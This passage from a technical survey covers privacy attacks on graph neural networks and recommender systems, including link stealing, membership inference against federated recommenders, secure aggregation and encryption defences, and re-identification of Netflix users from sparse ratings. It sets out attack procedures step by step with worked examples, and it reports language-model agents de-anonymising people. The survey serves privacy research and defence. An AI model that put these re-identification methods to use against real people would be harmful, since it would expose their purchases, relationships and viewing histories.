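Much of the research on recovering links from graph neural networks concerns classifiers rather than recommenders. A node classifier assigns each node to a category, such as the subject of a paper in a citation network. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced a link-stealing attack in which the attacker sees the probabilities the classifier gives to each category and tries to infer which nodes are linked.

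The attack works because the network mixes information between neighbours, which tends to give linked nodes similar predictions. Suppose a classifier that sorts papers into three subjects gives paper A the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), paper B (0.58, 0.32, 0.10) and paper C (0.10, 0.20, 0.70). The cosine similarity is 0.999 between A and B but only 0.38 between A and C, so the attacker would guess that A is linked to B but not to C.

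An outsider could obtain such predictions through ordinary business. In the paper's example, a social network uses another company's tool to detect fake accounts and may send that company predictions about its users to help fix problems, without intending to reveal who is connected to whom.

The attacker may also have any combination of the nodes' attributes, some of the real links, and a shadow dataset containing a different graph. The researchers designed an attack for each of the eight possible combinations. An attacker with none of this information measures the distance between two predictions and chooses a cut-off. One who knows some of the links can use them to train a classifier to recognise other linked pairs.

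An attacker with a shadow dataset trains a shadow model on it, as in the membership attacks. The shadow and target models may have different numbers of categories, so the attacker cannot compare their probabilities position by position. The attack instead uses eight measures of the distance between two predictions and features based on their entropy, which measures how evenly each prediction spreads its probability across the categories.

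The team tested the attacks on eight datasets, and several AUCs exceeded 0.95. Knowing some of the real links helped the attacker most, followed by knowing the nodes' attributes and then having a shadow dataset, which worked better if it came from the same field as the target. On Citeseer, a citation network, the AUC was 0.878 for an attacker who knew only the attributes and 0.977 for one who had all three kinds of information.

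Much of that success may have come from predicting likely links rather than extracting them from the classifier. The attributes-only attack that He and colleagues describe measures the distance between two nodes' attributes, which requires no access to the classifier. Papers with similar attributes are more likely to cite each other, so the 0.878 may reflect guesses based on that similarity. Part of the rise to 0.977 came from links that the attacker already knew. The stronger evidence of leakage is that the attacks outperformed conventional link prediction, which uses a partial graph but not the classifier's output.

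### When the attacker has to supply the neighbours

In those experiments, the attacker gave the classifier a node's identifier, and the classifier looked up the node's links in its stored graph. Many newer systems are inductive, meaning they can classify nodes that were not in the training graph. Anyone querying such a system must supply the node's attributes and neighbours, and an attacker cannot include the link they are trying to discover.

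Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, tested attackers with three levels of knowledge about the graph. The least informed knew none of the links and submitted each node with only a link to itself. The second supplied the node's known neighbours, and the third also supplied those neighbours' neighbours. The team compared ten attacks with link-prediction methods that did not use the target model.

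Even without knowledge of the graph, the attack beat those methods by 14.2% in AUC on DBLP, a network built from a computer science bibliography. Attacks that combined the model's predictions with attributes or features of the known graph beat them by an average of 6.5% across six datasets.

When a query includes no neighbours, the model cannot use the hidden link to compute its output, so the attacker's advantage must come from something the model learned in training. The model may have retained traces of individual links, or it may have learned which kinds of nodes tend to have links. Learning such general patterns would improve the attacker's guesses without showing that any particular link had leaked. Wu and colleagues also found that their attacks held up better than link prediction when node similarity varied, which could help an attacker find links that the nodes' attributes would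 not suggest. This points towards real leakage, but removing individual links and retraining the model would test this more directly.

Other researchers have tried to detect links by changing the graph. To test whether nodes u and v are linked, the attacker adds a fake node a next to u and records the prediction for a. They then add another fake node, b, next to v and check the prediction for a again. A large change suggests that b influenced a through a link between u and v. However, the prediction may also change when u and v have no link, for example if an unrelated person follows u between the two queries.

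### Disguising the links

A classifier's operator could hide links by altering its predictions before releasing them. Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed *GRID*, a defence that makes linked nodes look like nodes a few steps apart. Making them look completely unrelated would require larger changes, and could reveal the links if no other pairs looked so different.

GRID alters only some of the nodes, chosen so that every link has at least one end among them. In the earlier example, altering paper A is enough to disguise its link to B. Changing A's probabilities from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) reduces its cosine similarity with B from 0.999 to 0.84. The first subject is still the most probable, so A's label does not change.

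The method guarantees that its alterations do not change any node's label. In tests on three citation networks and two chemical datasets, it reduced the accuracy of link-stealing attacks to around 50%, about the same as guessing. It also balanced protection and performance better than the five existing defences it was compared with.

GRID guarantees that the labels stay the same, but it does not guarantee that the links stay secret. Differential privacy adds noise that formally limits what the output can reveal about a link. GRID may be weaker against an attacker who uses only the labels and not the probabilities, because it leaves the labels unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested a defence that released only labels and found that their attacks still worked in most cases.

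Adding noise to the scores without changing the order of the recommendations would leave a top-K list the same, so it would give no protection against someone who sees only that list. To hide a purchase from that person, the shop would have to change some of the recommendations.

### What carries over to recommenders

The link-stealing studies and GRID all concern node classifiers, so we cannot infer from their success rates how well the attacks would work on a recommender. The attacks compare the outputs for two nodes of the same kind, whereas each link in a user-item graph connects a person to a product. The person may have a list of recommendations, but the product has no equivalent list to compare with it.

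An attacker could compare Ana's list with Ben's instead, but customers in a user-item graph link only to items, so two customers are at least two steps apart even if they bought the same item. Similar lists may mean that Ana and Ben bought the same things, or only that they have similar tastes. Even if the attacker could tell that they shared a purchase, the comparison would not show which item.

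An attacker with the embeddings or scores could compare a user directly with an item. A recommender might then leak links more readily than a classifier, because it is trained to give high scores to recorded interactions. The RecLiRA tests in the previous section support this, since the attack worked well against LightGCN when the attacker could see the probability of each interaction. MINER, which needs only a top-K list, targeted recommenders that use a knowledge graph.

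Ordinary recommendation lists contain much less information about past purchases because shops usually leave out items the customer already owns. Such a shop would leave the meter off Ana's list even if her purchase gave it a high score. In principle, its absence could still be a clue. If the shop recommends the meter to almost everyone with Ana's other purchases but not to her, she may already own it. But the meter may also be missing because it is out of stock or another item narrowly outscored it.

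Training creates another problem for the attacker. Many recommenders learn partly by lowering the scores of randomly chosen user-item pairs with no recorded interaction. If Ana and the novel were one of those pairs, their score would carry a trace of training even though Ana had never bought the novel or perhaps even seen it. An attacker who detected that trace would still have to work out whether it came from a purchase.

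Separating leaks from predictions in a graph recommender requires two versions of the deletion test. Removing Ana's meter from the graph but keeping the trained starting vectors would show how much her current links reveal. Removing the meter and retraining would also show what training had encoded from it in the starting vectors.

### Finding hidden ties between users

Some recommenders also use a graph of friendships, follows or declarations of trust between users. These social recommenders assume that people who know each other often like similar things, so a private friendship can influence which items a user is recommended. *Social Relation-Level Privacy Risks and Preservation in Social Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether an attacker could recover such ties from recommendation lists.

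According to the survey of membership attacks by He and colleagues, the attack can work in two ways. The simpler version needs only the users' recommendation lists. If Ana and Ben receive unusually similar lists, the attacker guesses that they have a social tie. But strangers with the same tastes may also receive similar lists, so the attacker can easily mistake shared interests for friendship.

The other version tries to separate those two causes. It requires a shadow social graph in which the attacker already knows who has ties to whom. The attacker also makes a graph from the recommendations, linking each user to the items on their list, because they cannot see what the users actually bought. A two-branch model then learns from the two graphs:

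- The social branch runs a graph neural network on the shadow social graph and produces an embedding for each user that reflects their connections.
- The behavioural branch produces another embedding for each user from the graph of recommended items.

The model combines these embeddings for each pair of users, and a classifier predicts whether the two are linked. If the behavioural branch captures similarities in taste, the classifier may be able to recognise the part of the users' similarity that comes from the social graph.

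The survey gives figures for a defence that the same team developed, but not for the attack's accuracy. Like RGL, the defence against MINER, it trains the recommender against an imitation attacker. The penalty for scoring pairs with ties differently from other pairs is approximately

√((μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>)² + (σ<sub>1</sub> − σ<sub>2</sub>)²)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in each group. If pairs with ties average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and other pairs average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is √(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.32. It reaches zero when both the averages and the standard deviations match. A few pairs with ties could still have unusually high scores, however, because two groups can have the same average and standard deviation without having the same distribution.

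The defence improved protection only slightly, by at most 6%, and reduced the recommender's performance by as much as 9.7%. If the 6% is a relative fall in the attack's accuracy, an attack that was right 80% of the time would still be right about 75% of the time.

The attacker needs to see other people's recommendation lists, which an ordinary customer usually cannot do, though a business partner might receive them or a website might make them public. Even with the lists, searching a whole site for ties would produce many false positives. A standard research dataset from Ciao, a product-review site whose members can say which other members they trust, has 7,375 users, or about 27 million possible pairs. If each user had 30 ties, about one pair in 246 would be tied. If an attack found half of those ties and wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs, about 17% of the pairs it flagged would be real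 ties.

The attacker may also infer a real relationship that was never in the recommender's data. Suppose Ana and Ben are cousins who have not connected on the site but receive similar recommendations because they grew up with the same books. An attacker who guessed that they know each other would be correct, but would not have recovered a link from the private social graph.

The harm also depends on the kind of tie. He et al. note that current work mostly tries to determine whether a connection exists. Learning that Ana follows a celebrity may matter little to her, but identifying a close friend or relative could expose a relationship she wanted to keep private.

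## What federated recommenders reveal to the server

In a federated recommender, the company receives only model updates and is not supposed to learn which items each user interacted with. Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, who presented an attack on such systems in *RAIFLE* (2025), noted that researchers had studied federated recommenders but nobody had deployed one. The evidence on what the updates reveal therefore comes from simulations with public datasets.

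### One round of training

The server keeps an embedding for every item, and each device keeps its own user's embedding. At the start of each round, the server picks a group of devices and sends them the current item embeddings. Each device combines these with its private user embedding, trains on its user's interactions, such as purchases, and uploads the updated item embeddings. The server then combines the group's uploads and begins another round.

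As in many other recommenders, the model also learns to give low scores to a sample of items Ana has not bought. With ten purchases and four sampled items for each, her device trains on 50 items.

The server can identify the 50 items by comparing the embeddings it sent with the ones it got back, since training changes only those 50. If the system learned from star ratings and sampled nothing, this list would be exactly the items Ana had rated. According to *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023), a server that sees a user's updates from two consecutive rounds can also infer the ratings. With sampling, the list alone doesn't show which ten items Ana bought, and a server that picked ten of the 50 at random would get two right on average.

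However, the server also sees how each embedding changed. If the score is a simple dot product, one training step changes item i's embedding by

η × (r − s) × p<sub>u</sub>

where η is the step size, r is 1 for a purchase and 0 for a sampled item, s is the model's current estimate of the chance that the user bought the item, and p<sub>u</sub> is the user's private embedding. Suppose Ana's embedding is (0.8, 0.2), η is 0.1 and the model gives every item a 50% chance. The glucose meter she bought moves by (0.04, 0.01), and a novel she didn't buy moves by (−0.04, −0.01). All her purchases move one way and all the sampled items move the other way. The server doesn't know her embedding, but it knows that the smaller group contains the purchases.

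In real systems, it is harder for the server to infer a user's interactions from an upload because the device takes many training steps before sending it and may use a neural network to compute scores from the embeddings.

### Repeated rounds

The sampled items also hide the purchases less well if the device chooses new ones each time it trains, because the purchases stay on the list while the sampled items change. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes choosing new items each time, although its attack uses only one upload.

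One dataset, from the games platform Steam, has 5,134 games and an average of 31 interactions per user. An average user's device would train on those 31 games and about 124 others. If the device picks the others at random for each upload, each of the 124 has a 2.4% chance of appearing in the next upload, so about three of them would be in both. A server that kept only the games common to both uploads would have about 34 candidates, 31 of them real. On MovieLens, where people have rated a much larger share of the catalogue, the server would need about five uploads to get a similarly accurate list.

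Yuan and colleagues did not test this, and a device could prevent it by using the same sampled items every time.

### Guessing the labels

Yuan's team assume a server that is "honest but curious": it follows the training rules but tries to learn what it can from the uploads. It doesn't know any of the user's interactions or their private embedding. It does know the learning rate and the ratio of sampled items to purchases, because it sets both. Their attack, which He and colleagues call IFed-MIA, works like this for Ana's 50 items:

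1. The server labels ten of the items "bought" at random and the other 40 "not bought".
2. It trains a stand-in for Ana's model on these labels, starting from the item embeddings it sent her and a user embedding of its own.
3. It measures the distance between each item's embedding in the stand-in and the one Ana uploaded.
4. It assumes that the labels of the ten closest items are correct and keeps them.
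5. It gives the remaining items new random labels and repeats the process until it has identified ten purchases.

On average, 34 of the 50 random labels will be correct, mostly because both sets of labels contain so many items marked "not bought". The stand-in therefore already somewhat resembles Ana's model, and correctly labelled items tend to end up closer to the embeddings she uploaded.

The idea came from a preliminary test in which the researchers knew every label except one. They trained one model with the correct label for that item and another with the wrong label, and checked which model's embedding was closer to the user's. The model trained with the correct label had the closer embedding between 79.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the system and dataset.

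### How many purchases the attack finds

The full attack, which starts with no known labels, was less successful. Yuan and colleagues tested it on federated versions of neural collaborative filtering (NCF) and LightGCN. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the attacker's guesses that are right with the share of the user's purchases that the attacker finds. The attacker guesses about as many items as the user bought, so the two shares are nearly equal, and an F1 of 0.6 means about six in ten guesses are right.

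| System | Data | Random guess | Clustering | IFed-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | MovieLens | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| NCF | Steam | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| NCF | Amazon phone products | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| LightGCN | MovieLens | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| LightGCN | Steam | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| LightGCN | Amazon phone products | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The clustering attack sorts the uploaded embeddings into two groups, based on the assumption that items a person likes resemble each other. It performed poorly, but it used only the embeddings themselves, not how far each had moved from the value the server sent.

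The survey by He and colleagues reports that IFed-MIA is over 90% accurate. That figure matches most of the results from the preliminary test, where the researchers already knew all the other labels, but it does not describe the full attack. For Ana's 50 items, an F1 of 0.67 means about 6.7 purchases correctly identified, 3.3 items wrongly marked as bought and 3.3 purchases missed, which is an accuracy of 87%. An F1 of 0.39 is an accuracy of 76%, lower than the 80% from answering "not bought" for every item. If the researchers picked the preliminary test's items evenly from each user's data, its lowest result, 79.7%, is also no better than always answering "not bought".

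The attack can do better with more computing time. When the server kept only the closest 10% of items in each repetition instead of 20%, the attack's F1 score on MovieLens with NCF rose to nearly 0.8.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. If the device samples evenly from the whole catalogue, most of the samples will be obscure, so a popular item on the list is more likely to be a purchase. Yuan's team found that the attack usually improved when the server knew which items were in the most popular 10%. They did not report how well a server could do by choosing the most popular items on the list.

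Users with fewer interactions were more exposed. The team suggest that this partly explains why the attack did worse on MovieLens, where the average user has 106 interactions, than on Steam or on Amazon, where the average is eight. They also suggest that LightGCN leaked less than NCF because more of its learning happens in the private user embedding. By the team's measure, users' embeddings on MovieLens moved about 30 times as far from their starting values with LightGCN as with NCF.

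### Adding noise or limiting the updates

A device can add random noise to the item embeddings before it uploads them. This is the usual form of local differential privacy in federated learning, although Yuan and colleagues report only the scale of the noise and not the strength of any formal guarantee. Their own defence adds no noise. Instead, it penalises the device for changing the item embeddings:

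loss = recommendation error + μ × (distance between the new and old item embeddings)

A larger μ keeps the item embeddings closer to what the server sent, so more of the learning happens in the private user embedding. The table compares the strongest noise tested with the value of μ that weakened the attack most. The hit ratio is for lists of ten items.

| System and data | F1 with no defence | F1 with noise | Change in hit ratio | F1 with penalty | Change in hit ratio |
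|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens | 0.59 | 0.25 | −54% | 0.21 | +1% |
| NCF, Steam | 0.67 | 0.22 | −67% | 0.21 | −10% |
| NCF, Amazon | 0.65 | 0.21 | −44% | 0.31 | −2% |
| LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.39 | 0.24 | −23% | 0.17 | −5% |
| LightGCN, Steam | 0.60 | 0.22 | −26% | 0.22 | −21% |
| LightGCN, Amazon | 0.43 | 0.22 | −13% | 0.23 | +7% |

He and colleagues summarise the noise test as making the attack up to 67% less effective while reducing recommendation accuracy by 65%. This is close to the result for NCF on Steam, which lost the most accuracy of the six cases. LightGCN tolerated noise much better. On Steam, a tenth as much noise cut the attack's F1 from 0.60 to 0.34 and lowered the hit ratio by less than 1%.

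The penalty usually harmed recommendation quality less than strong noise did, but Yuan and colleagues state that it did not reduce the attack to random guessing in every case. With NCF on Amazon, the attack's F1 never fell below 0.31. Strengthening the penalty sometimes made the attack more successful. With LightGCN on Amazon, raising μ from 0.1 to 1 increased the F1 from 0.23 to 0.33. A device cannot determine in advance which value is best.

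A more basic reason to doubt the penalty is that the server still receives the exact changes, even though they are smaller. In the dot-product example, a meter that moved by (0.0004, 0.0001) would still move in the opposite direction from the novel. The server could train its stand-in models with the same penalty, but Yuan and colleagues do not describe such an attack. The penalty also does not hide which 50 items the device trained on.

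### An attack that pools several users' data

A newer attack, CiCo-MIA, assumes a better-informed attacker. A survey by He and colleagues describes it, citing a 2026 paper by Chen, Bai and others. The attacker uses interactions from several clients to build a shadow model of the recommender, then draws a causal graph of how users and items influence each other. Counterfactual reasoning is then used to estimate the effect of particular interactions and remove the influence of others that could distort the estimate. This has a similar purpose to the deletion test.

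According to the survey, CiCo-MIA remains effective against local differential privacy because it keeps about 30% of its original performance. That is evidence of effectiveness only if random guessing scores well below this level, which may not be the case. In Yuan's tests on Steam, IFed-MIA kept 33% of its original F1 against NCF after noise was added, but was barely better than guessing.

### When the clients are shops

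*FedCRF* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower leakage from a federated recommender in which each client is a whole shopping domain, such as kitchen goods or food. Each client holds the purchases of thousands of customers and uploads only item embeddings, which it derives from product descriptions.

To test for leakage, the researchers assumed that an attacker had intercepted the embeddings. For each item, the attacker found the most similar other items and guessed that the same people had bought them all. The F1 score of these guesses ranged from 0.009 to 0.054 and was highest when the attacker used only the most similar item.

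These scores are not comparable with Yuan's, because IFed-MIA picks a user's purchases from a list on which one item in five is a purchase, whereas an average product in the kitchen data has about 14 buyers among 18,028 customers. Random guessing on the kitchen data would give an F1 of about 0.0008. The attack scored 0.013, roughly 16 times as much, but the attacker would still be wrong about nearly everyone.

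The test also may not measure leakage. The attacker needs to know who bought the similar items, which the system is meant to protect. An attacker who knows this could use the public product descriptions to find two similar kettles, then guess that people who bought one also bought the other. Guo and colleagues did not compare the attack with a version that used only the descriptions. They also did not test an attack like IFed-MIA, which would be less useful here because no upload belongs to one person.

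FedCRF also differs in who can see customers' purchases. It hides them from the central server and the other shops, but the shop where Ana bought her meter still has the full record.

### Personalised models

Some federated recommenders adapt the item embeddings to each user. *Beyond Personalization* (2025) plots the embeddings that several systems upload, coloured by whether the user had interacted with each item. In the personalised systems, the two groups separated clearly, so the server could learn a lot by inspecting the embeddings. The plots for FedMF and FedNCF, which do not personalise the item embeddings, revealed little. But Yuan's results for NCF show that a server can extract purchases without such a visible pattern.

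Uploading only the shared part of a personalised model may not hide which items a user interacted with. If a device trains the shared and personal parts together, each affects the other, and the shared part still revealed some users' interactions. The method proposed in *Beyond Personalization* therefore personalises the model in a separate step and keeps the resulting numbers on the device. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) found that uploads also significantly expose users' private attributes.

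### Hiding individual uploads

IFed-MIA depends on seeing one person's upload. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the total for a group. In a common version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are updating the first number in the meter's embedding:

| | True change | Shared with Ana | Shared with Ben | Shared with Cleo | Sent to server |
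|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.04 | | +7.31 | +2.50 | 9.85 |
| Ben | −0.01 | −7.31 | | +4.10 | −3.22 |
| Cleo | 0 | −2.50 | −4.10 | | −6.60 |
| Total | 0.03 | | | | 0.03 |

The secret numbers that devices add to their updates cancel when the server sums them, so the server gets the right total without learning what each device contributed. It also can't tell which items a device trained on, provided every device sends a number for every item. That could be a lot of data in a shop with millions of products. *Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2021) describes a recommender that uses secure computation to mask its updates in roughly this way.

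The total can still reveal something about rare items. If only one device in the group trained on the meter, the total change to the meter is that device's change, although the total does not identify the device. If the meter kept changing in rounds that included Ana and seldom changed in others, the server's operator might suspect that her device was training on it. Other devices' sampled items would make this pattern harder to see.

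Graph recommenders need more than a total, because a device that holds only its own user's purchases cannot follow paths through other people's. In *Lossless and Privacy-Preserving Graph Convolution Network for Federated Item Recommendation*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) encrypt the item identifiers, so the server can connect two people who have the same coded item without learning which product the code represents. Each device also adds fake items to its list. The team report that their system recommends as well as one trained on a central copy of the data, whereas earlier designs lost accuracy because they added noise or left out part of the graph calculation.

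### What encryption leaves open

*PADER* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) removes the central platform. Each user keeps their own embedding, ratings and list of friends, and each seller keeps the embeddings of its items. Users and sellers train the model together using Paillier encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by unencrypted ones, without being able to read the encrypted numbers.

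Ben's score for the glucose meter shows how this can work. The seller encrypts the meter's embedding, (0.7, 0.1), and sends it to Ben's device. The device multiplies the two encrypted numbers by Ben's own, 0.9 and 0.2, and adds the results to get an encrypted 0.65. It cannot decrypt this, so it adds a random number, say 5.20, and sends the sum back. The seller decrypts 5.85, which reveals nothing about the score, and returns it. Ben's device subtracts 5.20 and has the answer. (A real system first converts the decimals to whole numbers.)

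This kind of calculation is slow, but Chen and Qian's team made it much faster by reordering the operations and packing several numbers into each encrypted message. One pass through about 500,000 ratings took less than three hours, though training a model normally takes many passes.

Even with encryption, the seller knows if Ben buys the meter, because it made the sale. PADER protects his rating, his friendships and the record of what he buys from other sellers.

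Encryption also cannot protect information that the result reveals. If a system lets users see exact scores, someone could replace their own embedding with (1, 0) and then (0, 1). The two scores for the meter would be 0.7 and 0.1, which together are its whole embedding. An embedding of 64 numbers would take 64 requests. In an ordinary federated recommender, an attacker doesn't need to do this, because the server sends the item embeddings to every device that takes part. Anyone who joins with a fake account therefore gets more access to the model than a customer of a conventional shop.

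## Identifying items and users behind anonymous vectors and ratings

Companies sometimes share the interactions themselves, with numbers in place of customers' names. An attacker who has such a file only needs to find a particular person's row, because the row already shows what that person bought. Calandrino and colleagues distinguish this attack from their own, which uses only a recommender's public outputs.

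Netflix published a file of this kind in October 2006, when it offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm. The file held about 100 million dated film ratings by 480,189 subscribers. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not find themselves reliably, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov asked acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of these people in the file. At most 1 of 306 ratings in the file differed from the first person's history, and at most 5 of 229 differed from the second's.

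### Why a few films are enough

Few users in a sparse rating matrix closely resemble any other user. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the overlap between two subscribers by dividing the number of films both had rated by the number that either had rated. Two subscribers who had each rated 100 films would need 67 in common to score above 0.5, and most subscribers did not score that high with anyone else in the dataset.

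Picking one subscriber's record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits, enough to halve the list 19 times. Knowing that the subscriber rated a particular film supplies 2 bits if a quarter of subscribers rated it, and about 10 bits if only one in a thousand did. Two films that obscure could therefore single out one person, provided the same people don't tend to rate both.

The attacker may misremember some details, so the algorithm scores every record instead of demanding an exact match:

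score = Σ w(i) × (e<sup>−Δr/1.5</sup> + e<sup>−Δd/30</sup>)

The sum covers the films the attacker knows about. Δr is the difference in stars between the attacker's information and the record, and Δd is the difference in days. The weight w(i) is 1/log n(i), where n(i) is the number of people who rated the film, so obscure films count for more.

Suppose the attacker knows that Ben rated an obscure film with 100 ratings and a blockbuster with 100,000. With natural logarithms, the films' weights are 0.217 and 0.087. The attacker has the correct star rating for the obscure film but is off by three days on the date. For the blockbuster, the attacker is off by one star and 14 days. Ben's record scores 0.217 × (1 + 0.905) + 0.087 × (0.513 + 0.627), or 0.51. A stranger's record that exactly matches the attacker's information about the blockbuster but doesn't include the obscure film scores 0.17.

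The highest score could still belong to the wrong person, especially since Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records. The algorithm therefore accepts the best match only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this rule by running the attack, removing the target's record and running the attack again. The algorithm usually found the record when it was present and reported no match after it was removed.

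Eight ratings were enough to identify 99% of records, as described in the section on fake accounts. Two were enough for 68% if the attacker knew the exact star ratings and the dates to within three days. An attacker with no dates could identify 84% from eight films outside the 500 most popular, even with two of the eight wrong. Ratings of such films were common, and 90% of subscribers had rated at least five.

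In those tests, the attacker's clues came from the target's own Netflix record. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried using the public ratings of a few dozen IMDb users as clues. For two of these users, the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best. For almost everyone else, the gap was at most 2. The researchers could not confirm either match, though chance is a very unlikely explanation for gaps that large. The low number of matches is only weak evidence that subscribers were safe from identification, because most Netflix subscribers were not in the file.

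The researchers described one of the two matched records. If the match was right, it exposed ratings that the user had not made public, including opinions of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *The Gospel of John*. The researchers' suggestions about the user's politics and religion were only guesses based on those ratings.

### The lawsuit and the cancelled second contest

Netflix announced a second contest in August 2009. This time the data would include customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, according to Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, which urged the company to cancel the contest. That December, subscribers sued Netflix on behalf of a proposed class of about 500,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Allege Netflix Failed to Protect ‘Anonymized’ Data, Violated Privacy Policies* (2010). One plaintiff, a lesbian mother from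 Ohio, sued as "Jane Doe". Courthouse News reported that the claims included violations of the Video Privacy Protection Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of people's viewing records.

Netflix settled the suit and dropped the contest in March 2010, so no court decided whether the first release had been lawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, had also opened an inquiry. In the letter closing it, Mithal (2010), an associate director at the agency, recorded Netflix's promise to give any future dataset only to researchers who had signed contracts limiting its use. Mithal did not say in the letter whether Netflix had broken the law.

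Researchers still use the file from the first contest, even though the second was cancelled. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents samples of 1,000 Netflix records and plain-English instructions to find the one that matched a few noisy ratings. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the older method both reached about 99%. Searching 1,000 records is much easier than searching all 480,189, and the matching record was always in the sample. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the attack no longer requires much skill than that it exposes more people.

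Matching is much harder when the clues come from a separate source. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to link users' comments in Reddit's main film forum with the same users' comments in smaller film forums. A language model turned the comments into lists of films with approximate ratings and dates, and the attack searched 9,781 candidates for matches. At a threshold where 90% of its matches were correct, it identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Comments contain much less information than a Netflix history, so these figures probably understate the risk to someone whose full history is in a released file.

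The traditional protection is to make the data less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with a range. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) argue that blurring a few attributes fails when a file has hundreds of observations per person. They say companies should have to show that nobody can link the anonymised data to individuals.

### Naming items from their text embeddings

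A shop could also withhold the names of its products. Suppose it sends a contractor a matrix that identifies both customers and products only by code numbers. The contractor needs some information about the products to make recommendations, so the shop includes a language model's embedding of each product's description. These embeddings don't depend on purchases, so by themselves they contain no information about customers. But if the contractor works out which code is the glucose meter, it can see which customers' rows include one.

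In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) showed that an attacker can often identify the items behind leaked vectors. The attacker runs public titles or descriptions through the same language model and compares the results with each leaked vector. For example, if the leaked vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the public descriptions of a glucose meter, a tent and a novel produce (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine similarities are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, so the attacker guesses the meter.

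The researchers tested six widely used language models on films from MovieLens and books from the book-rating site GoodReads. They drew catalogues of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 items from the 10,000 most popular in each dataset. The attacker had either the titles alone or descriptions that an AI model had written independently of the shop's text. In another set of tests, they leaked 1,000 vectors and gave the attacker a list of 2,000 to 4,000 candidates that included all the right answers.

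They measured success by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct item in the attacker's ranking. If the correct items came first, second and fourth, the MRR would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. Random guessing among 1,000 items scores about 0.007. These are the results for a model called MiniLM-L6, with columns for the text the shop had embedded:

| Catalogue | Attacker's text | Title and description | Description only | Obfuscated description |
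|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 films | Titles | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 films | Descriptions | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 5,000 films | Titles | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 films | Descriptions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 books | Titles | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 books | Descriptions | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

An MRR of 0.80 means the attacker's first guess was right for 60% to 80% of the films. Leaving out the title gave surprisingly little protection, perhaps because plot summaries often mention names or phrases from it. The other five models also leaked, though less in some cases. For 1,000 books, when the attacker used titles as text, the MRR against titles and descriptions ranged from 0.73 to 0.95.

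Results for 3,000 candidates were almost the same whether the shop had leaked 1,000 vectors or 3,000, because the attack ranks candidates for each vector separately. An attacker who knew the shop's exact catalogue might do better by also using the fact that each title belongs to only one vector. But the correct item was always on the attacker's list, so the tests did not measure how often the attack would confidently name a product the shop doesn't sell. They also left out rare items, which are often the sensitive ones and may have fewer public descriptions.

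### From items to people

Beková and Alves then used the same similarities to identify users. The attacker has a matrix of ratings by anonymous users, a text embedding for each coded film, and a few of the target's ratings. For each of the target's ratings, the attacker compares the film the target rated with the films to which a candidate user gave the same number of stars, and keeps the highest similarity. The candidate's score is the sum of these similarities.

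Suppose Ana gave a submarine thriller five stars and a musical two:

| Candidate | Closest five-star film | Closest two-star film | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| User 2 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| User 3 | 0.80 | No two-star ratings | 0.80 |

User 1 is the best match. The attacker can find Ana's row this way without knowing which code stands for which film, but needs the item attack again to read the rest of her history. If that attack misidentifies a film, the attacker will believe that Ana watched a film she never saw.

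The paper plots the results for MovieLens with 3,000 candidate films. The correct user's MRR rose quickly as the attacker learned more ratings, and a few ratings were often enough. The scoring rule is cruder than the one used on the Netflix data, so a better rule might expose more people. It gives no extra weight to rare films, and an error of one star leads to a search of the wrong films. It also favours people who have rated many films, since they are likely to have given the right number of stars to something similar.

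### Hiding the text or the encoder

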